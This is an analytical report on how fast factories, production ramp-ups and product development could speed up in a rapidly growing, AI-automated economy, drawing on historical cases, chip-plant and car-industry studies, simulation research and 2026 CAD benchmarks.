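The casting line starts more parts per hour only because it scraps more of them. Its equipment costs two to three times as much for the same output. Its moulds also wear out after 30,000 to 100,000 castings, so it would use up one to four a year, whereas stamping tools can last for millions of parts.

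Savings on buildings might make up some of the difference, since Tesla reported a 40% smaller factory. The evidence on total cost is mixed. Strano and colleagues cite a 40% reduction in manufacturing costs for the Model Y's rear floor. They also cite a benchmark in which a cast front end made in Europe costs about a third more than a conventional one, mainly because aluminium is expensive.

Carmakers seem divided as well. Stellantis has said it will not adopt the process (Henry, *Has the shine come off gigacasting's appeal?*). Tesla replaced the Model Y's front casting with a conventional structure, though All About Industries says the reasons are unclear.

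### Electric motors and the factory built around them

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and all the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use. The first factories to use electric motors, in the 1880s, replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Owners later gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, and finally put a motor on every machine.

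Little of the gain came from saving power, since fuel or purchased electricity was only 0.5–3% of production costs. Without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, move parts with overhead cranes and run one department without the others. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose 20–30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from early adopters at technical meetings, so they probably describe better results than most factories got.

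Even so, adoption took decades. David (1990) estimates that electric motors supplied about 5% of the power driving factory machines around 1900 and 50% roughly two decades later. Devine finds that a motor on every machine became the most common arrangement only after the First World War, some forty years after the first factory motor. Owners did not want to scrap working equipment, so the new layout spread mainly through new plants. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and many small firms couldn't get electricity until the power companies expanded.

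### What happened to capital and building time

Devine reprints figures showing that output per hour of work in American manufacturing as a whole rose by 87% between 1879 and 1919. Output per unit of capital fell by half over the same period, even though the bottle machine, high-speed steel and the assembly line all arrived in those years. Either these inventions saved too little capital to noticeably affect the total, or firms added so much machinery to replace workers that it cancelled out the savings.

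After 1919 the trend reversed. Output per unit of capital rose by 52% in ten years, and by 1953 it was 2.4 times its 1919 level. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the reversal to the new electric factories, which needed significantly less fixed capital. Part of the rise is an accounting effect, since factories stopped running their own generators and bought power from companies whose equipment isn't included in the figures. The improvement also didn't last. The maximum growth rate in Binder's calculations has more than halved since 1947.

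A decade of unusually fast progress, run by people, would cut the doubling time in the one-sector model from 15.5 months to just over 11, if the whole 52% gain were real and the half-year lag stayed the same.

The next table compares the inventions. The times are approximate because it is often hard to say when an idea began or when a process became reliable.

| Invention | From first idea to reliable production | Output from a given amount of equipment |
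|---|---|---|
| Bessemer converter | 3 years in Sheffield, longer elsewhere | much higher per furnace, and still rising in the 1870s |
| Motor on every machine | 40 years | 20–30% higher in reported cases |
| High-speed steel | 2 years, after 18 years of cutting tests | 2–4 times higher during cutting |
| Bottle machine | 5–7 years | uncertain |
| Assembly line | 1 year | probably higher |
| Float glass | 10 years | at least 25% higher per melting furnace |
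| Large castings | over 30 years of smaller castings first | a third to a half as much per dollar of equipment |

Hardly any of the inventions shortened the time it takes to build a factory. Electric motors helped a little, since roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts and a plant could expand without stopping production. Large castings probably make building slower, because the moulds and their fittings can weigh more than 100 tonnes and need reinforced foundations. Housing construction has been hard to automate for decades, partly because building sites are outdoors and no two are the same, according to American Affairs' account of Potter's work. Factory sites have some of the same problems. History therefore offers much better evidence that machines can become more productive than that factories can be built faster, though a large gain needs both.

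### Why the successes are a biased sample

Historians write about the assembly line because it worked. They have less reason to study the many process ideas that engineers abandoned, so a list of famous inventions can't show how often a promising redesign fails. General Motors, for example, pursued full automation in the 1980s, while Toyota kept people more involved and got more out of less advanced technology, according to American Affairs. More recently, Tesla planned to cast a car's entire underbody in one piece, but had reportedly paused the plan by May 2024, according to Strano and colleagues.

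Each success also covered only one process. If lathes and similar tools made up a tenth of an economy's capital, tripling the output of each tool would reduce the capital needed for the same total output by less than 7%. To double three times as fast, an economy would need comparable gains in most of its industries at about the same time. Potter notes that large improvements often come together because one change makes others possible, as electric motors did with cranes and new layouts. That makes simultaneous gains more plausible within one factory, but it is weaker evidence for simultaneous gains across hundreds of industries.

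However, these inventors were mostly trying to save wages, so past gains could understate what engineers would achieve if they were trying to make robots and factories that copy themselves quickly.

### Which delays faster thinking could remove

Ford's engineers had the assembly line working well within a year because each trial was quick. Moving workers, changing the line's height or replacing a rope with a chain takes days at most. Better designers could have skipped many of these trials, and robots could have run the rest without breaks.

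Coordination caused much longer delays, and AI could probably remove most of them. In the 1890s engineers were already discussing a motor for every machine, but toolmakers, factory owners and power companies each had to adapt to the others. The American steel industry partly solved this problem by relying on one expert, Holley. According to Advanced Materials & Processes, he built or advised on nearly all of the 15 Bessemer plants in the United States by 1875. AI engineers could advise every plant at the same time.

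Reluctance to scrap old equipment would also delay new designs less in a fast-growing economy. Bessemer announced his steelmaking process in 1856, but British output of iron made by the older method did not peak until the 1870s (King 2018, *The zenith of iron and the transition to mild steel*). In an economy that doubles every year, half of all equipment is less than a year old, so a better design takes over quickly even if nobody scraps anything.

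Running more tests at once could speed up the search for inventions like high-speed steel, but only up to a point. Taylor's cutting tests lasted 26 years, used 800,000 pounds of steel and iron, and included 30,000 to 50,000 recorded experiments (Bates). If each experiment took an hour, a hundred lathes running day and night could do 50,000 in three weeks. The real speedup would be smaller because the results of one set of tests determine what to try next, though better theory might also make many tests unnecessary. High-speed steel may not have been hard to find, either. A steelmaker's survey in 1901, quoted by Simcoe, found that fairly fully developed high-speed steels had appeared from several sources at almost the same time.

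Float glass would be harder to speed up. Tests had confirmed the idea by March 1953, but Pilkington then needed a series of test plants, and the glass was not clear enough at first (Glassonweb (2012)). The company announced the process in 1959, and it became consistently reliable and profitable only in 1962–63 (Pilkington). Better designers might have needed fewer plants. But if they needed four, one after another, and robot crews built each in three months, the fast end of Binder's range, development would still take a year. An economy growing at the baseline rate would double in that time.

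Wear takes a long time to measure in durable parts. A cutting tool may wear out within hours, so engineers can test thousands of them quickly. A casting mould that lasts for 100,000 castings, at 100 seconds each, takes almost four months to wear out even if the press never stops. Engineers can run many presses side by side to find early failures, but that doesn't shorten the time it takes to test a mould's full life.

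## How long new products take to reach full production

Float glass took three or four years to become reliable and profitable after Pilkington announced it, and most new products go through a similar ramp-up. Time-to-volume is the time from the first saleable unit to planned full output. Many high-technology firms have shifted their focus from reaching the market first to shortening time-to-volume, according to *An Exploratory Study of International Product Transfer and Production Ramp-Up*, a case study of hard disk drives.

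### What slows a new line down

Three things determine how far a line falls short of its design rate: how much of the time it runs, how fast it runs, and its yield, the share of units good enough to use. These multiply, so moderate shortfalls in each can combine into a large one. A line designed for 60 units an hour that runs 60% of the time, at 70% of its intended speed and with a 70% yield, makes fewer than 18 good units an hour, about 70% below its design rate.

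The first units usually come out slowly while engineers look for the right settings, and many fail inspection. Jammed feeders and badly placed sensors stop the line, and between stoppages engineers keep the speed down because running faster causes more defects. As output rises, a supplier who could pick out a hundred good parts by hand has to deliver ten thousand, and some don't fit. Engineers respond to each problem by changing a part, a tool or a setting, which can cause new faults. *Production planning for a ramp-up process in a multi-stage production system* (Kim, Glock and Emde, 2021) describes the early process as often poorly understood and in need of costly adjustments. The line reaches its planned rate once new faults become rare.

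Scrap is expensive during this period. If a fifth of the units fail, each good one costs 25% more. The loss is greater when a plant could sell everything it makes, because each failed unit also takes up machine time that could have produced a good one. For this reason, Bohn and Terwiesch's *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* finds that yield matters most when capacity is short, as it always would be in an industrial explosion.

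### Giving up output now to get more later

A plant has to run experiments to raise its yield, and these take machine time away from production. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, model this tradeoff as a decision managers face in every period. Prices are often highest during ramp-up, so lost production costs the most then. But learning is also worth more early on, because an early improvement benefits more of the units that follow.

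A hypothetical plant shows the trade-off. It can start 1,000 units a week, and without experiments its yield stays at 50%, so it makes 500 good units a week. If it spends a fifth of its time on experiments, it makes only 400 good units in the first week, but its yield rises by two percentage points a week until it reaches 90% after 20 weeks. Its weekly output overtakes that of the plan without experiments in week 8, and its total output catches up in week 14. From week 21, with the experiments finished, it makes 900 good units a week.

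Terwiesch and Bohn's model assumes that learning comes from deliberate experiments, so the model needs supporting evidence from real plants. The experiments aren't worth running if the product is on sale for only ten weeks. Managers also won't run them if they believe that yield rises by itself as volume grows, which is one of the mistakes about the sources of learning that Terwiesch and Bohn examine.

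### Evidence from chip plants

The best evidence comes from semiconductor factories in the 1990s. A chip goes through hundreds of operations, and a speck of dust can ruin it. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields rose through deliberate work to improve them, not as a by-product of volume. Plants that assigned more engineers to solving problems learned faster. But engineers were scarce, and debugging a new process took them away from the plant's older processes, which then improved more slowly.

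Companies also lost some knowledge when they moved a process from a development plant to their main factory, because the knowledge was specific to the place where engineers had acquired it. Companies did better if they had a dedicated development plant, put it near the factory, and installed the same equipment in both. Even with identical equipment, makers of memory chips couldn't fully reproduce factory conditions in a development plant, because their main factories produced so many more chips.

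Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, used real yields from eight processes for making the same kind of memory chip to estimate how much low early yields add to the cost of each good chip. They assumed that every wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, cost $1,000 to make, or about $15 per chip before losses. At that cost, one early producer with poor yields would have paid almost $14 more per good chip than the best producer. The differences between producers narrowed over time but remained after three years.

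The price of a new memory chip fell so quickly that these producers lost more by starting late than by starting badly, so they had good reason to begin production before they understood the process. The length of a ramp-up is partly a choice that depends on prices, and firms might choose differently in an economy with other priorities.

### Evidence from cars, ships and robots

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) examines detailed records from a large carmaker's assembly plant, including how learning at hundreds of separate processes added up to productivity for the whole plant. Workers were important in finding improvements but did not retain most of the resulting knowledge, which was consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. That makes copying easier, because a company can reproduce a written procedure or a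 modified tool more easily than a worker's experience.

The Liberty ships, American freighters built during the war, are a famous example of learning by doing. Sixteen American shipyards delivered 2,580 of them. Calship in Los Angeles, one of the largest yards, took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour to build its first, and 48 days and 475,000 hours to build its last. At the four largest yards, building times fell by a factor of roughly six to ten, and labour hours by a factor of two to nearly four.

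Learning explains only part of this. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went through the yard's records and found several other causes:

- The yard wasn't finished. Calship laid its first keel while builders were still working on the yard, so the first ships had to do without much of the equipment that later ones used. The inefficiency of the first dozen or so ships may account for half of the wartime gain in productivity.
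- Capital kept arriving. The money for the yard's original 14 berths made up only a third of its total investment. Later spending bought bigger cranes, welding equipment and more space for building large sections away from the berths.
- Quality fell. Bonuses for fast work encouraged bad welding, and more than a tenth of all Liberty ships developed fractures.

In 1997 Thompson concluded that learning explained almost none of the productivity gain. Thompson's 2001 version is more cautious, finding that estimates of the learning rate are sensitive to the new data on capital and that part of the gain came from lowering quality. The 2001 conclusion seems safer, since yards also had to learn how to use the cranes.

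Calship set its record of 31 days per ship in June 1943, about 29 months after construction of the yard began. An economy that doubled every year would have grown more than fivefold in that time. Still, the shorter building times show that builders can greatly cut the construction lag if they have enough equipment and can work on many sections at once.

Too much automation slowed the ramp-up of Tesla's Model 3. In mid-2017 the company planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year. It made about 2,400 in the entire last quarter, and first made 5,000 in a week at the end of June 2018. Elon Musk, its chief executive, admitted in April 2018 that excessive automation had been a mistake. Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts and added an assembly line in a tent that relied more on manual work. A fully automated economy couldn't fall back on manual workers, so it would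 need robots flexible enough to take over when a specialised machine failed.

The gap between actual and target output is wider at RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory run by the American company Agility. It makes roughly 150 to 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. RoboFab is weaker evidence than the Model 3 of how fast a factory can raise output, because most humanoids can't yet do much useful work and Agility may have few orders.

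### How fast whole industries have ramped up

Denain and Rivière also estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3½ years |
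| Drones | about 16 million | under 3 years |

The types made in small numbers grow fastest. Denain and Rivière trust the humanoid figure least, because it starts from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

Wars show how quickly production can grow when demand suddenly jumps. The next table gives the yearly growth factors that Denain and Rivière collected for six products. The last column converts them into doubling times.

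| Product | Yearly growth factor, before and after | Doubling time, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25, then 2.8 | 37 months, then 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57, then 4.47 | 9 months, then 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32, then 1.91 | 30 months, then 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0, then 4.65 | no growth, then 5 months |
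| Camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11, then 1.32 | 80 months, then 30 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0, then 1.7 | no growth, then 16 months |

Denain and Rivière say that shocks sped up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. They divide the yearly growth factor with the shock by the factor without it, which makes the change look smaller than it was. US fighter production has a ratio of 2.2, for example, but its doubling time fell by a factor of more than four. Drones are below the range, with a ratio of 1.2, and synthetic rubber is far above it.

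The wartime doubling times of 5 to 13 months are similar to the baseline for an industrial explosion, but they were possible because car factories switched to military vehicles, which let tank production grow much faster than the total stock of machines. An economy that already used every factory to make more factories would have no car plants to convert. Synthetic rubber is a better comparison because its makers had to build new plants. Creating that industry took four years, even with huge government funding.

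New robot factories would also take time to build. Denain and Rivière estimate that the fastest projects in China take six to nine months, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Suppliers would have to expand too. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's design needs six planetary reducers, gearboxes that give a small motor enough force to move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else buys any. The study assumes human engineers and workers and mostly leaves out robots that help build robots, so it can't show how fast an automated economy would ramp up.

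### What better engineers could change

Superhuman engineers would help most with diagnosis. Human engineers need a lot of time to find which of hundreds of steps made a chip defective, and the plants Hatch and Mowery studied never had enough engineers. AI engineers could watch every machine on every line, including the older lines that human engineers neglect when a new process arrives.

They could also share what they learn. If a hundred plants were identical, each could test a different change and all could adopt the ones that worked. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) analyses the simplest way to protect such knowledge, which is to freeze the process while the plant learns to run it. Changing the process may improve it, but also makes some of the existing knowledge obsolete. One drawback of identical plants is that they all share any undiscovered fault.

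Engineers could also shorten ramp-up by designing lines around steps that already work. Appleyard and colleagues found that chip processes with a higher share of new steps took longer to develop, and one manager told them that every new module brings at least one major problem. But a line made only of familiar steps is unlikely to be much better than the old one, so some of the time saved comes from giving up improvements. Better simulation might catch some of the problems with new steps before production.

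Some delays would remain however good the engineers were:

- Random variation. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used yield data from five chip plants to estimate how often this variation would mislead engineers running experiments. Suppose yields vary between wafers with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a two-point improvement, engineers need about 400 wafers made the old way and 400 made the new way. If they halve the variation, they need about 100 of each.
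- Rare faults. If a fault affects one unit in 10,000, a line has to make about 30,000 units for a 95% chance of showing it even once. At one unit a minute, that takes three weeks without a stop. A hundred identical lines could do it in five hours, unless the fault comes from slow wear, as in a casting mould.
- New tools. A fault often hides the next one, because the line stops before it gets that far. If five faults appear one after another and each requires a new tool that takes four weeks to make, the tools alone take 20 weeks.

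### Why immature lines cost a fast economy more

In today's economy most production lines are years old, so a slow start hardly affects total output. If the economy doubled every three months, three-quarters of all lines would be less than six months old. The table shows how much output is lost at different speeds of growth if each new line takes six months to rise steadily from zero to full output. The first row assumes 3% growth a year and lines that last 20 years.

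| Doubling time of the economy | Lines less than six months old | Output lost to ramp-up | Extra output a redesigned line needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 12 months | 29% | 15% | 18% |
| 6 months | 50% | 28% | 39% |
| 3 months | 75% | 46% | 85% |

The last column compares a redesigned line that has to go through the whole ramp-up with a copy of an old line that runs at full output from its first day. Output in the first few months counts for much more in a fast economy, because the machines a line makes early can make more machines. Today a redesign that is 2% better can be worth restarting the ramp-up for. At a three-month doubling time, the new line would have to make 85% more than the old one. If AI engineers cut the ramp-up to six weeks, the required gain would drop to 18%.

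Experiments add less value when the economy grows faster, for the same reason. In the invented plant, they increase the value of all future output, discounted to the start, by more than 60% if the economy grows at 0.7 per year, but by less than 20% if it doubles every two months.

Builders could avoid much of this by taking a single plant through the ramp-up and then copying it exactly. This works only if the knowledge transfers, and the chip plants lost some of it even between nearly identical factories. The pilot plant also takes time. If it needs six months and the economy doubles every three months, builders will have added three times the original stock of machines, all to the old design, before the first copy of the new plant starts work.

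## How far simulation replaces physical prototypes

Before a plant can ramp up production, engineers have to develop the product it will make. They choose a concept, design every part in detail and simulate the design on a computer. Then they build physical prototypes, test them and order the tooling (the moulds, dies and fixtures for making the product in volume). A prototype cycle is one round of building a prototype, testing it and changing the design.

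Each round of prototyping takes weeks or months, mostly because of physical work. For a new robot gearbox, a workshop might need three weeks to make the parts without production tools and a week to assemble them and fit sensors. The gearbox then runs under load for six weeks, and engineers spend two more finding out why a bearing failed and revising the design. Infinitely fast engineers would cut this twelve-week round to ten. They could save much more time by getting the design right in fewer rounds. Faults also cost more to fix as a product moves from design to prototype to production, as the Lean Enterprise Institute points out.

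### What simulation has saved so far

In *The effect of “front-loading” problem-solving on product development performance*, Thomke and Fujimoto (2000) describe two ways for carmakers to find faults earlier in development. A company can pass on what it learned about faults and fixes from one project to the next, or it can use tools such as simulation to find faults before building a car. Their field study at Toyota found that problem-solving had moved to earlier stages. They recommend combining quick simulations with late prototypes, which are slower but closer to the real product.

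In the mid-1990s some Japanese carmakers cut their engineering time per model from about 30 months to 20 or less. Simulation doesn't account for all of that reduction. *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an earlier study of 29 car projects that had already linked speed to overlapping the steps of a project and to how companies organised the work.

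Simulation has replaced more hardware in crash testing than in any other area. Norris describes BMW's crash simulations as accurate enough by about 2000 to replace physical tests. BMW later reorganised development so that engineers got their first physical test results only after the company had made the production tools. This saves whole rounds of prototypes, but makes any fault the simulation misses very expensive to fix. Regulators moved more slowly. BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026) announced that German authorities had accepted some simulations as equivalent to physical tests. BMW called this a first for any carmaker, but it still crashes real cars too.

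Boeing's 777 airliner, launched in 1990, shows the limits of assembling a design on screen. Designers modelled the parts in three dimensions and checked whether any collided. Boeing built a full-size mock-up of the nose, found that the digitally designed parts fitted, and cancelled the other mock-ups. But digital assembly only checks whether parts fit, so Boeing still needed about eleven months of flight tests with nine aircraft. The 777 took more than four and a half years from launch to first service, slightly longer than the 767 had taken without this method.

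### Why Chinese carmakers need half the time

Chinese carmakers aim to develop a new model in 18 to 24 months, while European and American companies often need twice as long, according to AutoTechInsight's *The real meaning of China Speed*. The consultancy AlixPartners found that the average Chinese-brand electric or plug-in hybrid model on sale in China was 1.6 years old, compared with 5.4 years for foreign brands (Mint). Western companies have started to catch up. Renault developed its latest Twingo in 21 months and expects to develop its next small car, the Dacia Hipster, in 16 (TechSpot).

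McKinsey's *Automotive product development* reports that Chinese carmakers do 65% of their testing virtually, compared with 40–50% elsewhere, and estimates that full use of virtual tests could halve the number of physical prototypes. McKinsey sells advice to carmakers, so the estimate deserves some caution.

Chinese companies also decide faster and test less before launch, two causes that have little to do with simulation. In Autocar Professional's *How Chinese car companies are forcing faster development times*, one executive said Western engineers wanted 24 months for a change that Chinese engineers expected to make in six. According to Mwanaspoti's *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, Chinese companies build far fewer prototypes, release cars that are good enough and keep improving them afterwards.

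Available figures don't separate these causes. AI managers could probably match the fast decisions, but testing less is riskier in an economy that copies its own machines. If the stock of a machine doubles every six months and a fault appears after six months of use, the number of faulty machines will have doubled by the time anyone notices.

### Simulators that learn from other simulators

An ordinary airflow simulation divides the air around a car into millions of cells and solves the flow equations in each one, which can take hours. A surrogate model is a neural network that learns to predict the simulation's results. Engineers train it on thousands of car shapes and the surface pressures the simulator calculated for them, and it can then estimate the pressures on a new shape almost instantly.

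*CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven such models on 8,150 simulated cars. The simulations took more than three million processor-hours, or about 370 per car. Most of the best models needed about 30 milliseconds to predict the pressure at 10,000 points on a car. Their error was 14–16%, on a scale where a model that predicted zero pressure everywhere would score 100%.

The models did worse on unfamiliar body types. When Elrefaie and colleagues trained them on only one or two of the three types and tested them on the rest, the error ranged from 17% to 50%. The error was highest when a model trained on estates and notchbacks (saloons with a separate boot) was tested on fastbacks. Fastbacks make up most of the data, so that model had also trained on far fewer cars, and the experiment can't show how much of the error came from the smaller training set and how much from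 the unfamiliar shape.

Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*. They took five models trained on one family of notchbacks and tested them on four other collections of vehicles, which differed in shape, wind speed, scale and simulator. The error was 4–28% on the original family and 58–204% on the others, so some predictions were worse than assuming no pressure at all. Further training on ten simulations from the new collection cut the error to 8–49%, but models trained only on those ten simulations did better than the pretrained ones in 23 of 40 comparisons.

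Crashes are harder for machine-learning models to predict than airflow, because a slight change in shape can make a beam fold in a different place, and the result may then change abruptly. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) gives this as a reason for using a simplified vehicle model and then checking the shortlisted designs with detailed simulations.

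*Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) reports that its model assesses a design in 2.6 seconds, compared with 15 minutes for the simulation, a 350-fold speedup. It also claims a speedup of up to 20,000-fold over simulating a whole car, which takes 10–15 hours. The 350-fold figure is the fairer one because the model's 2.6 seconds are for a much simpler structure than a whole car.

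The computing needed to train a surrogate reduces the gain further. If engineers run 5,000 simulations to train one, they have to use it on more than 5,000 designs before it saves any computing, assuming each training simulation takes at least as much computing as the simulation the surrogate replaces (*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026)). *Breakeven complexity* (2026) suggests that surrogates may become more worthwhile as the simulations get harder. An economy that wanted a million variants of the same crane would easily save more computing than the training used. A crane that worked on a new principle would need new training data, and existing surrogates are least reliable on such designs.

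A surrogate also reproduces the errors of the simulator it was trained on. The simulations behind *CarBench* differ from wind-tunnel measurements by up to 3–5%. Surrogates let designers compare many more ideas before they build anything, but only physical measurements, not more simulated training data, can show that the simulator is wrong.

### What simulation still predicts poorly

Dassault Systèmes (2020), which sells simulation software, says that BMW's earlier crash simulations predicted the behaviour of the whole car well but needed better models of local damage to sheet metal and spot welds. A vendor has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness. Several other things are difficult for similar reasons:

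- Friction and contact. The grip between a robot's finger and a metal part depends on surface finish, oil, dust and temperature. Engineers usually measure it, because they can't calculate it reliably for real surfaces.
- Wear. A common formula says that the volume of material lost is proportional to load times sliding distance. The constant in the formula can differ by factors of thousands between pairs of materials and types of lubrication, so it has to come from a test.
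- Fatigue. Repeated loading makes cracks grow. In some metal parts, lifetime falls with roughly the tenth power of stress. If a simulation underestimates the stress by 10%, such a part lasts only about 39% as long as predicted (1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰).
- Welding and casting defects. A part breaks at its weakest point, which may be a gas bubble whose position varies from one casting to the next. A simulation can show where bubbles are likely, but not how many a particular factory will produce.
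- Adding up small tolerances. If 20 parts in a row can each be 0.1 mm too long or too short, random errors mostly cancel and the total is typically within about half a millimetre. If one worn tool makes all of them too long, the total is 2 mm. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows how the errors behave until the production tools have made some parts.

Faster computers would help only modestly with these problems, because the missing inputs are measurements. Better theory could reduce the number of measurements needed, and designers could reuse the ones they have. An AI with good data on a hundred standard materials, joints and lubricants would need few new tests for a machine that used only those.

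### Building quickly and breaking things

SpaceX relies more on physical tests. Between December 2020 and May 2021 it flew five prototypes of the upper stage of its Starship rocket to about 10 km and tried to land them upright. The first four were destroyed, three while trying to land and one minutes after touching down. The fifth landed intact.

Flight-testing prototypes suited this rocket because the hulls were welded steel, which is cheap and quick to work with, and the next prototype was usually well under way when the last one exploded. Each flight also tested effects that are hard to calculate in combination, such as propellant sloshing in the tanks while the rocket flipped over and its engines restarted. No one was on board, and most faults appeared within minutes.

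Each round of testing took longer with larger prototypes. The first flight of the complete rocket, in April 2023, badly damaged the launch pad, and the second came seven months later. Rapid testing also does little to reveal faults that develop slowly, such as wear.

### A 36-month project

Suppose a new machine takes 36 months to develop, with 40% of the time spent on design, 40% on prototypes and tests, and 20% on tooling. These proportions are invented, and the example assumes that the stages do not overlap. The table shows how long the project takes as AI and robots speed up more of it, and how much an economy that doubles every year would grow in that time.

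| What changes | Design (months) | Prototypes and tests (months) | Tooling (months) | Total (months) | Growth of the economy meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.4 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 36 | 8-fold |
| Instant design | 0 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 3.5-fold |
| Instant design, half the testing time | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 2.3-fold |
| Instant design, a tenth of the testing time | 0 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 1.6-fold |
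| The same, with tooling four times faster | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.2-fold |

Perfect, instant design would make the project only 1.7 times faster if the other stages stayed the same. Once testing is short, tooling takes most of the remaining time. Overlapping the stages would help, for example by cutting moulds while tests are still running, but a failed test would then mean scrapping moulds as well as prototypes.

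### What else could shorten the tests

Robots could build many prototypes overnight, so designers could test alternatives side by side. According to *Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering* in MIT Sloan Management Review, Toyota considers more designs than its competitors and delays some decisions longer, yet may have the fastest development in the industry. Companies that commit to one design early can lose a lot of time fixing it if it was a bad choice. With cheap robots, a company could build and test a dozen gearbox designs in the first round instead of one.

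Testing many copies of the same design at once saves less time when parts fail from wear than when they fail at random. In the Weibull model, a standard formula for failure times, running n copies shortens a test by a factor of n^(1/k), where k is 1 for random failures and higher for wear. With 100 copies, a 14-week test takes one day if k is 1 and three weeks if k is 3. Engineers also have to know k, which they usually learn from parts that have already worn out.

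Designers could also choose machines that are easy to simulate, with bolts instead of welds, familiar alloys instead of new ones, and thicker parts than the calculation requires. In the fatigue example, about 10% more steel would make up for the 10% error in stress. The heavier machine takes longer to copy, but the added time may be less than another round of tests would take.

Tests also get shorter if machines don't have to last as long, as in a fast-growing economy. A gearbox that has to last one year needs a tenth as much running time in its life test as one that has to last ten.

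### Whether thought or testing sets the pace

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that intelligence alone won't produce capable robots quickly. It describes research on touch-sensitive skins, artificial muscles and magnetic gears, and says that AI would be very useful for finding materials and arranging sensors. But a simulation is a poor substitute for seeing how a skin survives a month of heavy use. The article therefore expects very good AI to reduce the number of design rounds but not eliminate them, so progress would be limited by how fast prototypes can be built.

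The opposing view is that better models and more parallel trials would remove most of the delay. Robots could wear out hundreds of skins at once, under heavier loads than normal, and AI could use the results to correct the simulation. If each round of testing improved the simulator as well as the product, each new product would need fewer rounds than the last.

A reader of the Inference Magazine article made a different objection, that the hardware may already be good enough. People learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, and a very capable AI should manage at least as well. Skilled AI control could postpone the need for new hardware, but it can't make a robot hand stronger than its hardware allows. The article cites an advanced five-fingered hand that can carry 4 kg, compared with 20 kg in each hand for an average man.

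The two sides disagree mainly about how many faults are of kinds nobody has measured before. For machines made from familiar materials and parts, the optimists have the better case. Carmakers have already halved development times with human engineers, though partly by testing less. Developing a new machine in a few months seems plausible if robots also make the tooling quickly. Inference Magazine's argument is strongest for new materials and processes, because the simulator has no data on how they fail until the first long tests supply it.

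## What AI systems have designed so far: parts, materials and robot bodies

To develop new machines in a few months, AI systems would have to choose good designs and learn quickly from failed tests. In 2026 researchers began to measure both abilities. Most of their experiments use an agent, which is a language model that can run software, read the results and try again.

### Drawing a part correctly

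A computer-aided design (CAD) model records a part as a series of steps, such as extruding a plate and cutting four holes in it. Each step has its own dimensions, so an engineer can change one dimension and the software rebuilds the rest of the part.

*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 combinations of language model and agent software on 100 tasks. A program scored each part from 0 to 100 by comparing its shape with a reference and measuring the specified dimensions. The table shows the mean scores for two successive Anthropic models, both running in the company's Claude Code software.

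| Task | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Best of the 13 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing (40 tasks) | 62.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Build a part from a written description (30) | 49.5 | 50.9 | 55.5 |
| Build a part, then change it (30) | 36.5 | 39.7 | 44.4 |
| All 100 tasks | 50.9 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

The newer model gained 22 points on drawings, but its gains on the other tasks are small enough that they could be due to chance. The scores are averages of partial credit, not pass rates. Systems earned perfect scores on only 15 tasks, and 30% of all attempts scored zero. On a plate with 86 specified dimensions, nine of the 13 systems scored zero, while one, Claude Fable 5.1, got every dimension right.

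The work is cheap, at least. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 overall and needed about 14 minutes and $3 per task.

Chen and colleagues at the company gNucleus AI left out assemblies, strength calculations and manufacturing. Their checker also accepts most dimensions within 1% of the target. On a 50 mm shaft, that allows an error of half a millimetre, ten times the gap the shaft may need to run well. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) claims that language models can't write blueprints to engineering tolerances at all, though it appeared in May, before the newest models.

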